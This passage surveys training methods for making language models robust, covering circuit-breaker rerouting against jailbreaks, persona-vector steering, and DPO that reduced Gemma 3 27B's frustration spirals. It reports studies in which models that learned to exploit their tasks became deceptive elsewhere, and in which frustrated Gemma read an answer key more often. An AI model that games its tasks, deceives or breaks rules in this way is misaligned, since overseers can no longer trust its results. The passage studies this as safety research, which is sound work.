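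Searching for harmful directions matters because they can be rare, as experiments by Hu and colleagues suggest. Training with random noise would therefore mostly expose the model to harmless disturbances. But the search can also find displacements that no text would ever produce, and the model then learns to resist them unnecessarily. Irpan and colleagues cite the need to repeat the search as a practical drawback.

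Unlike a ceiling on the gain, this method limits only the effects of small disturbances near the training examples. A typo that moves the first vectors by more than ε is a larger disturbance than any the model was trained on.

### Making harmful states unusable

Representation rerouting, which *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* introduced in 2024, deliberately pushes some activations away from their usual values. It needs one collection of harmful text and one of harmless text. In simplified form, the loss has a different term for each:

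harmful text: max(0, cosine similarity of h and h₀)

harmless text: ‖h − h₀‖

The first term penalises activations that still point in a similar direction to the original model's activation, h₀, and the second penalises any change from h₀. For example, if h₀ for a harmful text was (3, 4), a new activation of (−4, 3) would be at right angles to it, so the first term would be zero.

The loss doesn't specify where a harmful activation should go, so the text may be incoherent instead of a polite refusal. This is acceptable if the only aim is to prevent the harmful answer, but less suitable for typos or distressed users, where the model still has to produce something useful. Irpan and colleagues describe a 2025 successor that increases the distance between activations for safe and unsafe answers. Both approaches depend on someone sorting the examples correctly.

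### Steering during training

Fine-tuning can itself shift a model's normal state. For instance, if the training examples flatter the user, the model may become more sycophantic in general. Preventative steering, from *Persona Vectors* by Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025), tries to prevent this by adding a vector for the unwanted trait during training and removing it afterwards.

Adding the vector during training pushes the model towards the trait, but it can keep the weights from learning that trait, because training changes them only as far as the examples require. Suppose fitting the examples requires a projection of 5 along the sycophancy direction, and the model starts at 0. Without steering, the weights have to supply all 5. If steering supplies 5 during training, the weights don't need to change, and the projection returns to 0 when the vector is removed. If steering supplies only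 3, training changes the weights to supply the remaining 2.

The arithmetic assumes that one direction captures the whole trait and that its effects add up, but Hewitt's counterexamples show that this can fail. Training may also teach the trait through other directions. The method changes the same weights that fine-tuning would have changed without it. It is designed to protect the model's baseline from its training data, so it offers no particular protection against an odd prompt later.

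A prompt can do something similar without access to activations. *Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (Jhaveri, Johnson et al., 2026) describes earlier work in which models that learned to exploit their tasks also became deceptive in other situations. When the training prompt told the models that exploiting the task was acceptable, they still learned to do it but did not become deceptive elsewhere. The proposed explanation is that the prompt breaks the link between exploiting a task and being a badly behaved AI, so learning to exploit the task doesn't require the model to adopt that character.

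### Fine-tuning Gemma to stay calm

Soligo and colleagues reduced Gemma's distress-like spirals with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to prefer one answer over another. They collected 280 frustrated answers from Gemma 3 27B to impossible number puzzles, and paired each with a calm answer to the same question at the same point in the conversation. For each pair, the standard loss is:

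loss = −log σ(β · [log(p(calm) / p₀(calm)) − log(p(frustrated) / p₀(frustrated))])

Here p is the probability that the model being trained gives an answer, p₀ is the same probability for the original model, β is a positive constant, and σ is the sigmoid function. The loss falls when the calm answer becomes more probable relative to the frustrated one. The loss has no term for activations, although the researchers trained LoRA adapters on every layer.

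The calm answers also came from Gemma. The researchers added reassuring remarks to the prompts, kept only conversations in which every answer scored 0 or 1 for frustration, and deleted the remarks before training. The model therefore learned to answer as if someone had reassured it. Irpan and colleagues' answer training similarly takes answers from a favourable prompt and pairs them with a difficult one.

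After one pass through the 280 pairs, the share of highly frustrated responses in the tests fell from 35 to 0.3 percent. The improvement carried over from number puzzles to other questions, ruder users and longer conversations. It also held when another AI model tried to provoke Gemma with dismissive remarks and threats. Soligo and colleagues found no drop in its scores on tests of math, reasoning and emotional understanding.

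A loss computed only from a model's answers could train the model to stop expressing a state without changing the state itself. Gemma's emotion scores on identical text were lower after training, which suggests that more than the wording changed. But those scores measure how strongly the activations favour emotional words, so they would miss a state that affects behaviour without favouring such words.

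Jhaveri and colleagues also study what they call functional welfare, meaning behaviour that resembles signs of good or bad wellbeing and varies with how well the model represents itself as doing. Rejecting Gemma 3 27B's answers raised several indicators of frustration and increased the rate at which the model read an answer key by 38 percentage points. Fine-tuning the model on its own narrated solutions reduced both frustration and rule-breaking.

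The difference remained when the original and fine-tuned models continued from identical conversation histories, so it must come from the weights. Without this control, the fine-tuned model's earlier calm replies could have kept it calm by themselves, since they become part of its input. Jhaveri and colleagues call their results preliminary, and they studied only one model, which is unusually prone to such spirals.

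Minimizing frustration may not be the right goal. Jhaveri and colleagues cite a theory that frustration helps people recognize when an approach isn't working, and they expect similar states to help models decide whether to persist. If so, a model that reacts to its tenth failure exactly as it did to its first might keep repeating the same mistake. Soligo and colleagues warn that in more capable models, removing the expression of emotion may leave the underlying cause in place. They would prefer developers to prevent the instability during the original assistant training.

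### Comparing the methods

All these methods require permission to train the model, but only some also require access to its activations:

| Method | What training aims for | Access to activations | Change it addresses | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| feature alignment | average features of a reference group | yes, and an SAE | jailbreaks, speech transcripts | MMLU 0.09% lower |
| activation consistency | original activations for the clean prompt | yes | wrong suggestions, jailbreaks | MMLU between 2.5 points lower and 1.9 higher |
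| answer consistency | original answer to the clean prompt | no | wrong suggestions, jailbreaks | Gemini answers 73.1% of harmless jailbreak-style requests, down from 98.1% |
| latent adversarial training | right answer despite the worst small displacement | yes | unforeseen attacks | a search at every training step |
| representation rerouting | new directions for harmful text, old activations for the rest | yes | jailbreaks | sorted harmful and harmless text |
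| preventative steering | the training examples, with the trait supplied from outside | yes | unwanted traits in training data | a vector for each trait |
| DPO on calm answers | calm answers over frustrated ones | no | repeated rejection | no loss found on three kinds of test |

These figures can't be used to rank the methods, because the researchers used different models and tests. A developer who can only fine-tune a closed model through its maker's service is limited to the two methods that compare answers.

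### When training makes a model too steady

A training method can also remove variation that the model needs. Meng, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Stability as a Liability*, trained models with 1 to 3 billion parameters under a feedback system that steadied their internal statistics:

x(next) = x − α f(x) + noise

Here x is the quantity being controlled, f gives the correction and α is the strength of the feedback. If f(x) = x and there is no noise, 60 percent of a deviation remains after ten steps at α = 0.05, compared with 11 percent at α = 0.2.

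In the three GPT-2 models with 1 billion parameters, high-frequency words made up 26 to 28 percent of the output without feedback, 61 to 68 percent at α = 0.05 and 100 percent at α = 0.2. The text became repetitive even though the training loss fell smoothly, so developers who watched only the loss would have missed the problem.

Meng and colleagues conclude that stable training in general causes this collapse, but their argument doesn't support that. They claim that standard training lets a model concentrate on a few of its training examples without penalty. Suppose the training text has two equally common sentences, and the model gives them probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01. The mismatch that standard training minimises is:

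0.5 ln(0.5 / 0.99) + 0.5 ln(0.5 / 0.01) = 1.61

It would be 0 if the model gave each sentence a probability of 0.5, and it grows without limit as the smaller probability approaches zero. Standard training therefore heavily penalises a model for neglecting a common sentence.

Their theorem also defines collapse unusually broadly, to include any model that puts nearly all its probability on sentences from its training text. A model that reproduced a million different training sentences equally often would count as collapsed, even though its output would be very varied. The experiment produced repetition rather than the memorisation the theorem describes. Since the models without feedback did not collapse, the feedback system most likely caused the repetition.

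The result applies only loosely to the methods in the table. In the work of Meng and colleagues and of Qiu and colleagues, stability is a property of the training process, meaning that the weights stay within bounds and the training corrections fade away. But the experiment shows what can happen when training pulls internal quantities towards fixed values without regard to meaning. Feature alignment comes closest to doing this, because all its problem prompts share one target. Activation consistency training is less exposed to this risk, because each prompt keeps its own target.

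Multiple-choice tests such as MMLU might not reveal a loss of variety, because a model can choose the right letter and still write monotonous text. Developers could sample several answers to each open-ended prompt in a set and compare their variety before and after training. They should also check the distances between the activations for different facts. If training reduces the displacement caused by typos from 6 to 3, but also reduces the distance between two facts from 10 to 5, the ratio is still 0.6. The model is then no better at telling a misspelling from a change of meaning, even though its activations move less.
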